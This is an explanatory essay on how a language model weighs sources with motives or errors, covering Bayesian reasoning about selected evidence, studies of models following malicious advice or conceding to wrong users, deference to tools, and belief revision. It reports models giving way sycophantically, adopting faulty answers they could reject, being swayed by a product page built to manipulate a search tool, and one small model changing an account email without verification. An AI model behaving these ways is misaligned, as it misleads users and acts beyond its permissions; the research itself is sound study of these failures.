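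Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France" were also among the most effective forms. A model that answers "London" after a supposition may only be playing along, as the speaker asked. Du and colleagues count this as following the claim, so their ranking partly measures cooperation instead of belief. Asking each model afterwards what the capital really is would help separate the two.

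## Reviews chosen by the seller: sources with a motive

A shop has ten customer reviews of a furnace and shows three favourable ones on its product page. Someone asks a language model whether the furnace is good, and the model reads the page. Suppose each review is favourable with probability 0.8 if the furnace is good and 0.4 if it is bad. If the shop picked the three at random, their likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.4)³ = 8, so a reader who thought the furnace was 50% likely to be good should now think it 89% likely.

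But the shop may show three favourable reviews whenever it has at least three. A good furnace almost always gets at least three favourable reviews out of ten, and a bad one does with probability 0.83. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.83, or about 1.2, so the reader's probability that the furnace is good should rise only from 0.50 to 0.55. The reviews are genuine and the page is identical in both cases, so the reader has to treat how the reviews were chosen as part of the evidence.

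| What the shop does | Reviews it has | Likelihood ratio of three good reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Shows three at random | 10 | 8 |
| Shows three good ones if it can | 5 | 3.0 |
| Shows three good ones if it can | 10 | 1.2 |
| Shows three good ones if it can | 20 | 1.004 |
| Shows every good one | 10 | 0.004 |

In the last row, the three good reviews are strong evidence *against* the furnace, because the other seven must be unfavourable. The ratio is (0.8/0.4)³ × (0.2/0.6)⁷.

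A reader rarely knows which rule the shop follows. Suppose the shop has ten reviews and is equally likely to choose three at random or to pick three good ones. The reader should average the probabilities of seeing this page under the two rules, not the ratios 8 and 1.2. This gives 0.756 for a good furnace and 0.448 for a bad one, a ratio of 1.7. The result is much closer to 1.2 than to 8 because a shop that picks its reviews is more likely to produce such a page.

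### Silence, talk and chosen tests

Economists have studied what a reader can learn from someone who wants a particular response. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose it, so the buyer should wonder what information he didn't show.

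Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. Suppose furnaces have test scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can publish the test certificate or keep quiet. If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also publish, and only scores of 1 would stay hidden.

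This argument assumes that sellers can't forge certificates, that publishing is free, that every seller wants to look as good as possible, and that buyers know the seller has a certificate and work out what silence implies. The result weakens if any of these assumptions fails. If half of the sellers never had their furnaces tested, sellers whose furnaces scored 1 or 2 can hide among them, and the furnaces of all the silent sellers average about 2.6. A model reading a single page usually faces the same problem, because it can't tell whether the author left a fact out or never had it.

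Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory of "cheap talk" covers sources that can't prove their claims. Suppose an adviser knows how much a client should spend on repairs, with every amount from £0 to £100 equally likely, but wants the client to spend £10 more than that. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want. The client can't believe an exact figure, because the adviser would inflate it. The most the adviser can credibly say is whether the right amount is below or above £30. The client then spends £15 or £65, the middle of each range. If the right amount is exactly £30, the adviser wants £40, which is £25 from both. Below £30 he prefers the client to spend £15, and above £30 he prefers £65, so he gains nothing by lying.

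If the adviser wanted £25 or more on top, his advice would carry no information. The theory assumes that the adviser faces no direct penalty for what he says, that the client knows the size of the bias, and that they deal only once, so the adviser has no reputation to lose. In the example, advice to spend little is also more precise than advice to spend a lot, because it narrows the amount to a range of £30 instead of £70.

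A source can also choose what to investigate. In an example from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns prior odds of guilt of 3 to 7 into even odds. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

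Here the prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance and reports the result, whatever it is. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so the judge's probabilities are correct. A judge who wrongly thought that the investigation incriminated only one innocent defendant in twenty would be 90% sure of guilt when the right figure is 50%. A model that reads a company's study of its own furnace can make the same mistake if it doesn't account for which rival the company chose for the comparison, or how long the test ran.

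### When a search does the choosing

Selection doesn't require a motive. If a model checks whether a furnace is noisy by searching for complaints about its noise, it will probably find some for any furnace that sells in large numbers. Searching this way might pick out three complaints from thousands of owners, much as the shop in the first example picked three good reviews from twenty, so the complaints also have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

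Search ranking adds another round of selection. A search engine may put a page first because it answers the question well, because the site is popular, or because the publisher worked hard to get it there. The model sees only the top few results, and several of them may repeat a single report. Some publishers now have a reason to write for the model. In December 2024, the Guardian reported a test in which ChatGPT's search tool read a product page prepared to influence it and gave an entirely positive assessment of the camera, although the page included negative reviews.

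Unlike a customer reading reviews that a shop has chosen, a language model that writes its own queries can also search for praise of the furnace's quietness, or for a test that covered every furnace on the market, and compare the results. When other software writes the query and passes on only the results, the model can't do this and should treat the results as selected by an unknown rule.

### Commissions and sponsored videos

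In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mechanisms by which people avoid being misinformed by others. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) summarises vigilance as covering both the speaker, who may be ignorant or ill-disposed, and the message, which may not fit what the listener already knows. A vigilant listener still accepts claims that survive scrutiny, so vigilance is not the same as distrust.

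Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested vigilance about motives in three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. They then saw a number from another player, who had easier images with the same answers, either as advice or as an answer they had "spied". Both models moved their estimates less towards advice than towards spied answers, and they moved them further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. This pattern is right because a competitor might give false advice but has no reason to write down a false answer for himself.

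When the models reasoned before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, compared with 34 to 37% for people. The researchers read this as too much trust. I'm not sure it is, at least for the spied answers, because the other player had the easier images and the models' first guesses were right only 18 to 44% of the time.

The second experiment used a standard of rational trust from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. A speaker chooses what to say according to

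joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain,

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to what the product is probably worth. Suppose a good product is worth 10 to the listener, a bad one costs the listener 10, and the speaker earns a commission of 10 on either. A friend with λ = 0.9 gets a joint reward of 10 for recommending a good product and −8 for a bad one, so the friend's recommendation is informative. A stranger with λ = 0.1 gets 10 and 8, and would recommend either. Without the commission, even this stranger would slightly prefer to recommend the good one.

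Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations on choices in finance, real estate and medicine. The speakers differed in closeness (for instance a stranger or a friend) and in payment, from nothing to $1,000. The models' answers had a correlation with the rational standard above 0.78 when they answered without reasoning first, and between 0.32 and 0.72 for reasoning models. A high correlation means that a model discounted recommendations more where it should have, though not necessarily by the right amount.

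The third experiment used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlation fell below 0.2, partly because other material in the transcripts distracted the models from who was speaking and what the speaker stood to gain. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives brought their judgements much closer to the standard. So these models could discount for a motive when the prompt made it obvious, but mostly didn't when they had to find it in ordinary text.

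### A conflict of interest in a chat thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace chat threads in which four sources reported figures for the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They placed each model's estimate on a scale where 0 was the average of the other sources' figures and 1 was the figure from one source, an analyst. Some threads included a disclosure, for example that an advertising agency had used the good results it reported to ask for double its fee.

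Disclosure changed the measure by only 0.018 on average. When the analyst alone disagreed with the others, adding a description of sound methods and statistics to the analyst's message changed the measure by 0.445.

This result is weaker evidence of indifference to motives than it seems. Several of the disclosures weren't about motives. One epidemiologist disclosed that the same model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before official surveillance detected it, which is a reason for more trust. Also, a reader who discounts the analyst lowers the measure, while one who discounts the other sources raises it, and these effects could cancel out in the reported average, which doesn't separate them.

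The experiment is more informative about sources that fake rigour, as a source with a motive might. With data on 2,400 accounts and a retention rate of 75%, the 95% confidence interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. In some threads the analyst gave an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossible for a sample that size. When asked to review this claim by itself, each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the threads, across all three subjects, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its reasoning about the threads, and in about two-thirds of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway.

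Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check each source's statistics, and conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. In their figures, though, two models were a little more selective than that. The instruction lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. A detailed checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance by 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. But the checklist named the kinds of error to look for, which nobody could do in advance for a real page.

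### Bad advice that models recognise and follow

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found that a source's motive affected what a model did. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among risky websites, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, which had the right answer, sent them suggestions under hidden instructions to either help or mislead.

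Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. A model's score without advice hardly predicted how well it resisted malicious advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could therefore tell good advice from bad fairly well when asked to rate it, yet they often followed bad advice without such a prompt. The small models that moved towards an answer from a declared malicious actor behaved similarly. But the ratings don't show that the models recognised a malicious motive and ignored it, because they rated the action rather than the adviser, and an honest adviser can also give bad advice by mistake.

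Robinson and colleagues built a program that uses the rating to decide whether to follow the advice. One copy of the model extracts the suggested action, a second rates it without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The program keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, here starting at 0.5, and updates it after each rating *v*. It treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability of such a rating if the adviser is benevolent and (1 − *v*)/2 as the probability if the adviser is malicious. It then applies Bayes' rule and moves λ part of the way to the result. If the suggested action differs from the one chosen without advice, the program follows the advice only when λ exceeds the model's own estimated success rate.

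The program recovered 36.4 points under malicious advice but lost 17.2 points under helpful advice. Much of that loss comes from the formula for λ, which is 0.5 + v²/4 after one positive rating v. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time on its own, λ exceeds 0.7 only if the rating is above 0.89, and helpful advice had an average rating of 0.54. In tasks with a single decision, the program therefore rejects most good advice that differs from the model's own choice.

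### Users who object

Basta and colleagues studied a source whose motive is unknown, a user who tells the model that its answer is wrong. The user may be correcting an error or trying to manipulate the model. For each of seven models, they collected questions the model consistently got right and questions it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, using the same wording for both groups, so the user was wrong about the first group and right about the second.

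They separate two properties that a simple count of concessions would mix. One is how readily the model gives way to anybody. The other is discrimination, or

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, F is the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, and z converts a share into standard deviations. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.68. One that gives way to both equally often has a d′ of 0.

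Two versions of GPT-6, Luna and Luna Pro, scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to wrong users at most 25% of the time. Three small Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way in 96 to 100% of all cases, although it changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check.

In some conversations the user claimed expertise or cited a textbook that the model couldn't open. Anyone can easily claim expertise, so by Crawford and Sobel's reasoning the claim should count for little when the user's interests are unknown. Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give way and made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Yet the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which should have helped any model that recognised the titles. More forceful wording mostly had no effect,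 though it made both GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

Giving way on an answer didn't predict giving way on an action. In a second study, the models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without verification. Ministral 3B made it without verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 followed a claim of authority. Here the models had a clear rule and the system's report on whether the user was verified, so they didn't need to judge the user's honesty.

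### The price of suspicion

Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survives re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted corrections from users who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave way less often to both kinds of user but was no better at telling them apart.

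The value of such caution depends on how often the source is wrong or hostile. For Llama, the instruction does more good than harm if over 41% of the users who object and claim authority are wrong, because it prevents 86 bad changes per hundred users who are wrong and blocks 61 good ones per hundred who are right. By the same calculation, Robinson and colleagues' program does more good than harm if more than 32% of advisers are malicious. They also tested a simple warning that the advice could be manipulative. It gained 18.1 points under malicious advice and lost 15.6 under helpful advice, so it helps overall only if more than 46% of advisers are malicious. These thresholds assume that all failures are equally bad. Installing a virus is worse than missing a bargain, so a lower share of malicious advisers could justify the caution. However, most people who offer help on most subjects aren't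 malicious.

A motive weakens a claim as evidence, just as the scanner fault did in the drug example, by bringing the likelihood ratio closer to 1, but it doesn't make the claim false. The shop's three chosen reviews still favour the furnace slightly, so a model would be making a new mistake if it lowered its opinion because the seller had praised the product. It should lower its opinion only if the seller left out something they could easily have shown.

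Sources with a motive are often also the best informed. The manufacturer knows the furnace's width and voltage better than any reviewer, and misstating them would only lead to returns. Selective disclosure can also help the reader. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that when firms use personal data about their customers to choose what to disclose, both sides can benefit. For example, a page that leads with the furnace's dimensions may help a buyer with a small cellar.

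When a manufacturer has a motive to leave out a fact, a model can consult a source with the opposite motive. Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that competition between interested parties can bring out information that each would hide on its own. If the furnace is noisy, its maker may not mention it, but a competitor probably will.

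## A calculator with a wrong answer: replacing one's judgement or adding to it

A language model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator output in its context gives 137. Kawada and Kellis (2026) use this example in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* because the mistake is easy to miss. The last digit is right, so a check of last digits (4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 is 7) would reject 138 but not 137.

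A calculator has no motive to mislead anyone, and it is normally better at arithmetic than its user. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people rely on one instead of calculating for themselves. That is usually sensible, but what should happen to the user's own reasons when they support a different answer?

### Two kinds of deference

Under *preemptive deference*, an authority's view replaces your own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in 2012. Suppose a virologist believes that a virus spreads through the air. On Zagzebski's account, if you recognise the virologist as an authority, her belief becomes your only reason for believing the same. You needn't forget your earlier reasons, but they no longer count for or against the claim. Under *evidential deference*, you add the virologist's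 view to your other reasons as very strong evidence.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes Raz's version. If an authority has a better record than you on some kind of question, always adopting its view lowers your rate of mistakes to the authority's. If you sometimes go by your own judgement instead, you will be wrong more often than necessary.

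Suppose the authority is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and you are right 60% of the time, independently. The authority is right and you are wrong in 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. So when you disagree, the authority is right about 93% of the time (0.38/0.41). If you followed your own judgement in a random fifth of the disagreements, your accuracy would fall from 95% to 88%, so the argument holds against that sort of compromise.

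The argument doesn't work against evidential deference done properly. A reader who weighs the two judgements also sides with the authority every time, and so is also right 95% of the time. The two readers differ only in their confidence, since the preemptive reader is always 95% sure, while the other is 93% sure after a disagreement and 97% sure after an agreement. Katherine Dormandy's objection to preemption, which Jäger reports, is that when you and an authority agree, the authority's view together with a good reason of your own supports a claim better than the authority's view alone.

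The two policies give different answers once the reader has stronger reasons. Suppose you check the question in two independent ways, each right 90% of the time, and both contradict the authority. The odds that the authority is wrong are 9 × 9 = 81 to 19, so you should be 81% sure that it is. With only one check, the odds would be 19 to 9 for the authority. If you overrule the authority only when both checks contradict it, you will be right about 98% of the time. Weighing the evidence here makes you right more often than the authority, whereas Raz thought that only complete preemption would bring a reader up to the authority's level.

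Readers who weigh an authority against their own judgement need to know how good that judgement is. Someone who is right 60% of the time but claims to be right 97% of the time would overrule the authority in every disagreement and still be right only 60% of the time. GPT-4o was similarly overconfident about the drug doses it remembered, so a model like that might do better to follow a good reference work every time than to weigh it badly.

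### When the authority is wrong

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject an authority's worst views. In her example, a pastor you trust tells you that women are morally inferior to men. If his view replaces all your reasons, you have none left for rejecting it. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* lists similar cases, including a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour and a calculator that displays "2+2=5". In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey concludes that people should never believe preemptively, though she also rejects always adding the authority's reasons to their own.

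Jäger points out that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated carefully that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him 5,500 feet was enough, and gave no explanation. Bocheński's reasons may have been good ones that the instructor hadn't considered. Jäger also thinks preemption overlooks understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, which pupils can't do if they drop those reasons.

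The best defence of preemption is Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*. They argue that an authority's belief normally results from a better evaluation of the evidence you already have. Learning what the authority believes therefore undercuts your own evaluation, much as news of the faulty scanner undercut the drug sheet.

On this defence, the two judgements are not probabilistically independent. Suppose you and a radiologist look at the same scan, and she notices everything you notice. Once you know her opinion, yours adds no information, so after a disagreement you should be 95% sure that she is right, not 93%. Ordinary weighing then gives the same result as preemption. But if you know about an old injury that isn't in her notes, you have new evidence, and it should count.

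Constantin and Grundmann allow some new evidence to count. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but you look at a clear sky and can't see it, you needn't defer to her, because your eyes are as good as hers. They explain this by saying that the question is outside her domain of authority. Jäger replies that she would then also lose her authority over you if you *did* see the comet, which is odd.

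Grundmann restricts preemption to reasons within the authority's field. A layperson can still reject a judgement because other authorities disagree or because it contains a logical mistake. Some outrageous judgements pass both tests, and Grundmann accepts that laypeople should believe them. For example, a beginner in logic should accept an instructor's word that an argument is valid even if it looks plainly invalid to the beginner.

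With these exceptions, the practical gap between the two views is small. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds similar exceptions into an evidential view. He thinks people should defer to a reliable AI system unless

- the question is outside the field in which someone has validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or
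- they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The same conditions make sense for a language model that uses a calculator. A model that has worked out the sum itself may have a reason of the last kind.

### Errors that a source and its reader share

The formula for the professor's suggestion assumed that a source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers. More generally, let *r* be the source's reliability, and let ν(v | y) be the share of its mistakes that land on *v* when the right answer is *y*. A report of *v* then favours *v* over *y* by a likelihood ratio of

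r / [(1 − r) × ν(v | y)].

Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 127 and 0.3 to 137 before seeing the calculator's output, and that the calculator is right 90% of the time.

| How the tool's mistakes are distributed | Chance of 137 if the answer is 127 | Likelihood ratio | Odds on 137 over 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 99 wrong answers | 0.001 | 891 | 446 to 1 |
| Half of them are this slip | 0.05 | 18 | 9 to 1 |
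| In the same proportions as the model's own doubts | 0.075 | 12 | 6 to 1 |

In the last row, the tool and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The model gives 137 three-quarters of the probability that it doesn't give to 127, so when the tool is wrong, it also answers 137 three-quarters of the time. This could happen if the tool is actually another language model trained on similar text.

The odds favour the wrong answer in all three rows, because the model starts with only a weak preference for 127 and the tool is usually right. But a check can reverse the result more easily in some rows than in others. Suppose the model works out the sum another way, as 4 × 30 − 8 + 15, and gets 127. If this result is 50 times as probable when the answer is 127 as when it is 137, the odds in the first row still favour 137 by about 9 to 1. The odds now favour 127 by more than 5 to 1 in the second row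 and by about 8 to 1 in the third. A model that wrongly assumes mistakes are evenly spread would therefore keep the calculator's answer after a check that should have led it to switch to 127.

### How much of the earlier opinion survives

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models with public weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in more than ten million trials. They measured three things separately for each problem: whether a model could solve it alone, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and what it answered when a user or a tool supplied that answer. On arithmetic, they also compared the probabilities that nine of the models gave to the supplied value and to the right answer, before and after the report. From these they estimated a *prior weight* w in

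log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the report.

A reader who follows Bayes' rule gives their prior judgement a weight of 1, and one who defers preemptively gives it a weight of 0. The nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model favours its own answer by 1,000 to 1, a weight of 0.65 reduces those odds to about 89 to 1, and a weight of 0.20 reduces them to about 4 to 1, before the report is counted as evidence.

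The weight was lower in every model when the value came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B had a weight of 0.00 for tools, which is what preemption would look like, but 0.60 for users. The models also adopted a user's wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". The median difference was about 18 percentage points, even though a user can write "my calculator showed" without having used a calculator.

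Models were especially likely to accept mistakes they tended to make themselves. The researchers identified each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong values of similar size. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the others only 6%. Testing a model with arbitrary wrong values would miss most of this danger.

A weight below 1 isn't always irrational, though. The standard of 1 assumes that the source is equally likely to make each of the mistakes being compared. Suppose again that the tool is more likely to give a particular wrong answer if the model also gave that answer a higher probability. The likelihood ratio is 12 for 137 but 1,200 for 138, because the model gave 138 a probability of only 0.003 and the tool would hardly ever give it by mistake. Either answer then ends up with odds of 6 to 1 over 127. The model no longer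 favors 137 over 138, so its measured weight would be 0 even though it followed Bayes' rule exactly.

This probably doesn't explain the results. People are more likely than calculators to make the mistakes a language model is prone to, so a reader reasoning this way should give users less weight than tools. All nine models gave users more weight.

### When consulting a source helps

The value of a source also depends on how well the reader would do without it. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong value close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved alone, it lowered their accuracy from 76% to 22%.

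Let G be a model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. If P₊ is higher than P₋, consulting a source of reliability r helps when

r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

A reader who always adopts the suggestion has P₊ = 1 and P₋ = 0, so the source must be more reliable than the reader to help, as the track-record argument requires. A model that is right 76% of the time alone and 22% of the time after a wrong suggestion can benefit from a source slightly less reliable than itself. If the model always accepts correct suggestions, the source must be right more than about 69% of the time. Since G varies from problem to problem, Kawada and Kellis conclude that neither always consulting the source nor never consulting it is the best policy for any of the nine models.

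### Rejecting an answer and then giving it

Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles that can be much harder to solve than to check. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Anyone can check a solution by going through the clauses.

When a user or tool supplied a solution that broke at least one clause, every model gave it as its answer 93 to 100% of the time. In separate trials, the models judged the same faulty solutions and could write out their working. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them. Yet the models adopted faulty solutions at about the same rate whether or not they had rejected them in the separate trials. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty solution when asked to solve the puzzle, even though it rejected them all when asked to check them.

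All the solutions in that checking test were faulty, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. A further test on individual clauses, some satisfied and some broken, suggests that most of the models could tell the difference. Eleven of them scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing would give 50%.

Preemption doesn't justify the models' failure to use a verdict, so they fail by the preemptive standard as well as the evidential one. A preemptive reader sets its own reasons aside because the source has earned that treatment, but these models deferred to different sources at much the same rate. Ministral-3B, for example, adopted 99.8% of the faulty solutions from tools and 99.0% of those from users. Constantin and Grundmann wouldn't recommend deference here, because checking the clauses is as good a method as any authority has, just like looking up for the comet. A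 broken clause is also the kind of logical mistake for which Grundmann lets a layperson reject an expert's view.

"Failure to use a verdict" is closer, but it covers two different failures. The checking and solving trials were separate, so a model solving the puzzle had no earlier rejection in its context. It may simply not have run the check. This fits the results on physics and biology problems, where the models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers in 45% of the cases with the least working but only 21% of those with the most. (A model may also take the supplied answer as the one it is supposed to give, which is a matter of training.)

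The other possibility is that a model has the information but its answer doesn't depend on it. Kawada and Kellis found some evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They could tell fairly well from the model's internal activations on arithmetic problems whether a supplied number had the right last digit. But strengthening or weakening that signal hardly affected the answers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the same intervention changed the rate at which the model accepted supplied values from 37% to 53%. So asking a model to check a calculator's result won't necessarily improve its answer, even if the check is correct.

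### Right and wrong suggestions

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared how ten models, most of them now old, responded to good and bad suggestions on four-option questions. A user proposed a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and the right option if the first answer was wrong. A model's *selectivity* is the difference between how often it changed its answer in the two cases. These six models show the range.

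| Model | Left a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.9% | 70.5% | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B deferred completely, although the user had shown no sign of being an authority.

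A model that adds the suggestion to its own opinion can have high selectivity without being able to tell good suggestions from bad. Suppose every suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 7. If the model gives a right answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested wrong option 0.03, it should keep its answer, because 7 × 0.03 is only 0.21. If it gives a wrong answer 0.50 and the suggested right option 0.30, it should switch, because 7 × 0.30 is 2.1. Selectivity depends heavily on whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemma3-4B's negative score would make sense only if it were more confident in its wrong answers. However, the three smallest models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so they may do better in ordinary use.

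Nee and colleagues also measured how far seven of the models shared one another's mistakes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.285. By a common approximation, seven equally correlated sources are worth

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) ≈ 2.6

independent ones. Taking the most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, which is worse than following the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 95.3%. When the researchers weighted each model's vote by the log-odds of its being right on other questions, accuracy rose to 96.2%. Weighing all seven thus beat simple deference to the best one by less than a percentage point. On nearly all the questions that Gemini got wrong, at least one of the others had the right answer, but their track records seldom revealed which one to believe.

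## A colleague in another city: which other beliefs to give up

Deciding to believe a source doesn't finish a reader's work, because the new claim may conflict with several older beliefs at once. Suppose a model believes that Ana works at a certain firm, that the firm is in Paris, and that its staff all live in the city where it is. It follows that Ana lives in Paris. But a document that the model has good reason to trust gives her home as Lyon. (Assume that nobody lives in two cities.)

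If the model accepts this, it can't keep all three old beliefs. Any of the other seven combinations of keeping and dropping them would be consistent, even dropping all three. Ana may work somewhere else, the firm may be in Lyon, or some of its staff may live far from the office.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes in 1985, and people call it AGM after their initials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. No real person believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what the person is *committed* to believing. With Cn(X) for the consequences of X, there are three operations:

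- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Expansion alone would ruin the model's beliefs about Ana. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the model would end up believing every sentence there is. It must first give up "Ana doesn't live in Lyon" and only then add "Ana lives in Lyon". The *Levi identity* states this in general, with ¬p for "not p":

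K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

AGM also gives six basic postulates that every rational revision should satisfy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The reasoner believes whatever follows from the new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The reasoner believes the new claim |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in except what follows from the old beliefs and the claim |
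| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the claim contradicts nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | A possible claim never leads to a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the claim makes no difference |

Two further postulates cover claims with two parts. If q is compatible with what the reasoner believes after learning p, then learning "p and q" must have the same result as learning p and then adding q.

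Any revision that accepts the claim about Lyon and drops just one belief can satisfy these postulates, so the model needs another basis for choosing which belief to drop.

### Two orderings, two cities for the firm

Gärdenfors proposed *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner would give each one up. Write p < q if p is less entrenched than q. The ordering has to meet several conditions. For example, if q follows from p, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since nobody can give up q and keep p. Any ordering that meets the conditions fixes exactly one contraction:

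q stays in K ÷ p if and only if q was in K and either p < (p or q), or p is a logical truth.

In the example, p is "Ana doesn't live in Lyon", so "Ana doesn't live in Lyon, or q" means the same as "if Ana lives in Lyon, then q". Under this rule, the model keeps an old belief q if it would sooner give up "Ana doesn't live in Lyon" than "if Ana lives in Lyon, then q". In the next table, a higher number means a more entrenched sentence.

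| Sentence | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't live in Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| If she lives in Lyon, she works at the firm | 3 | 3 |
| If she lives in Lyon, the firm is in Paris | 2 | 1 |
| If she lives in Lyon, the firm's staff all live where it is | 1 | 2 |

Under ordering 1, the model keeps Ana's job and the firm's address, and gives up the belief about where staff live. Under ordering 2, it keeps her job and the belief about staff. It then follows that the firm is in Lyon, although the document didn't mention the firm. If the last two sentences both had a 1, the model would give up both and keep only the belief that at least one of them is true.

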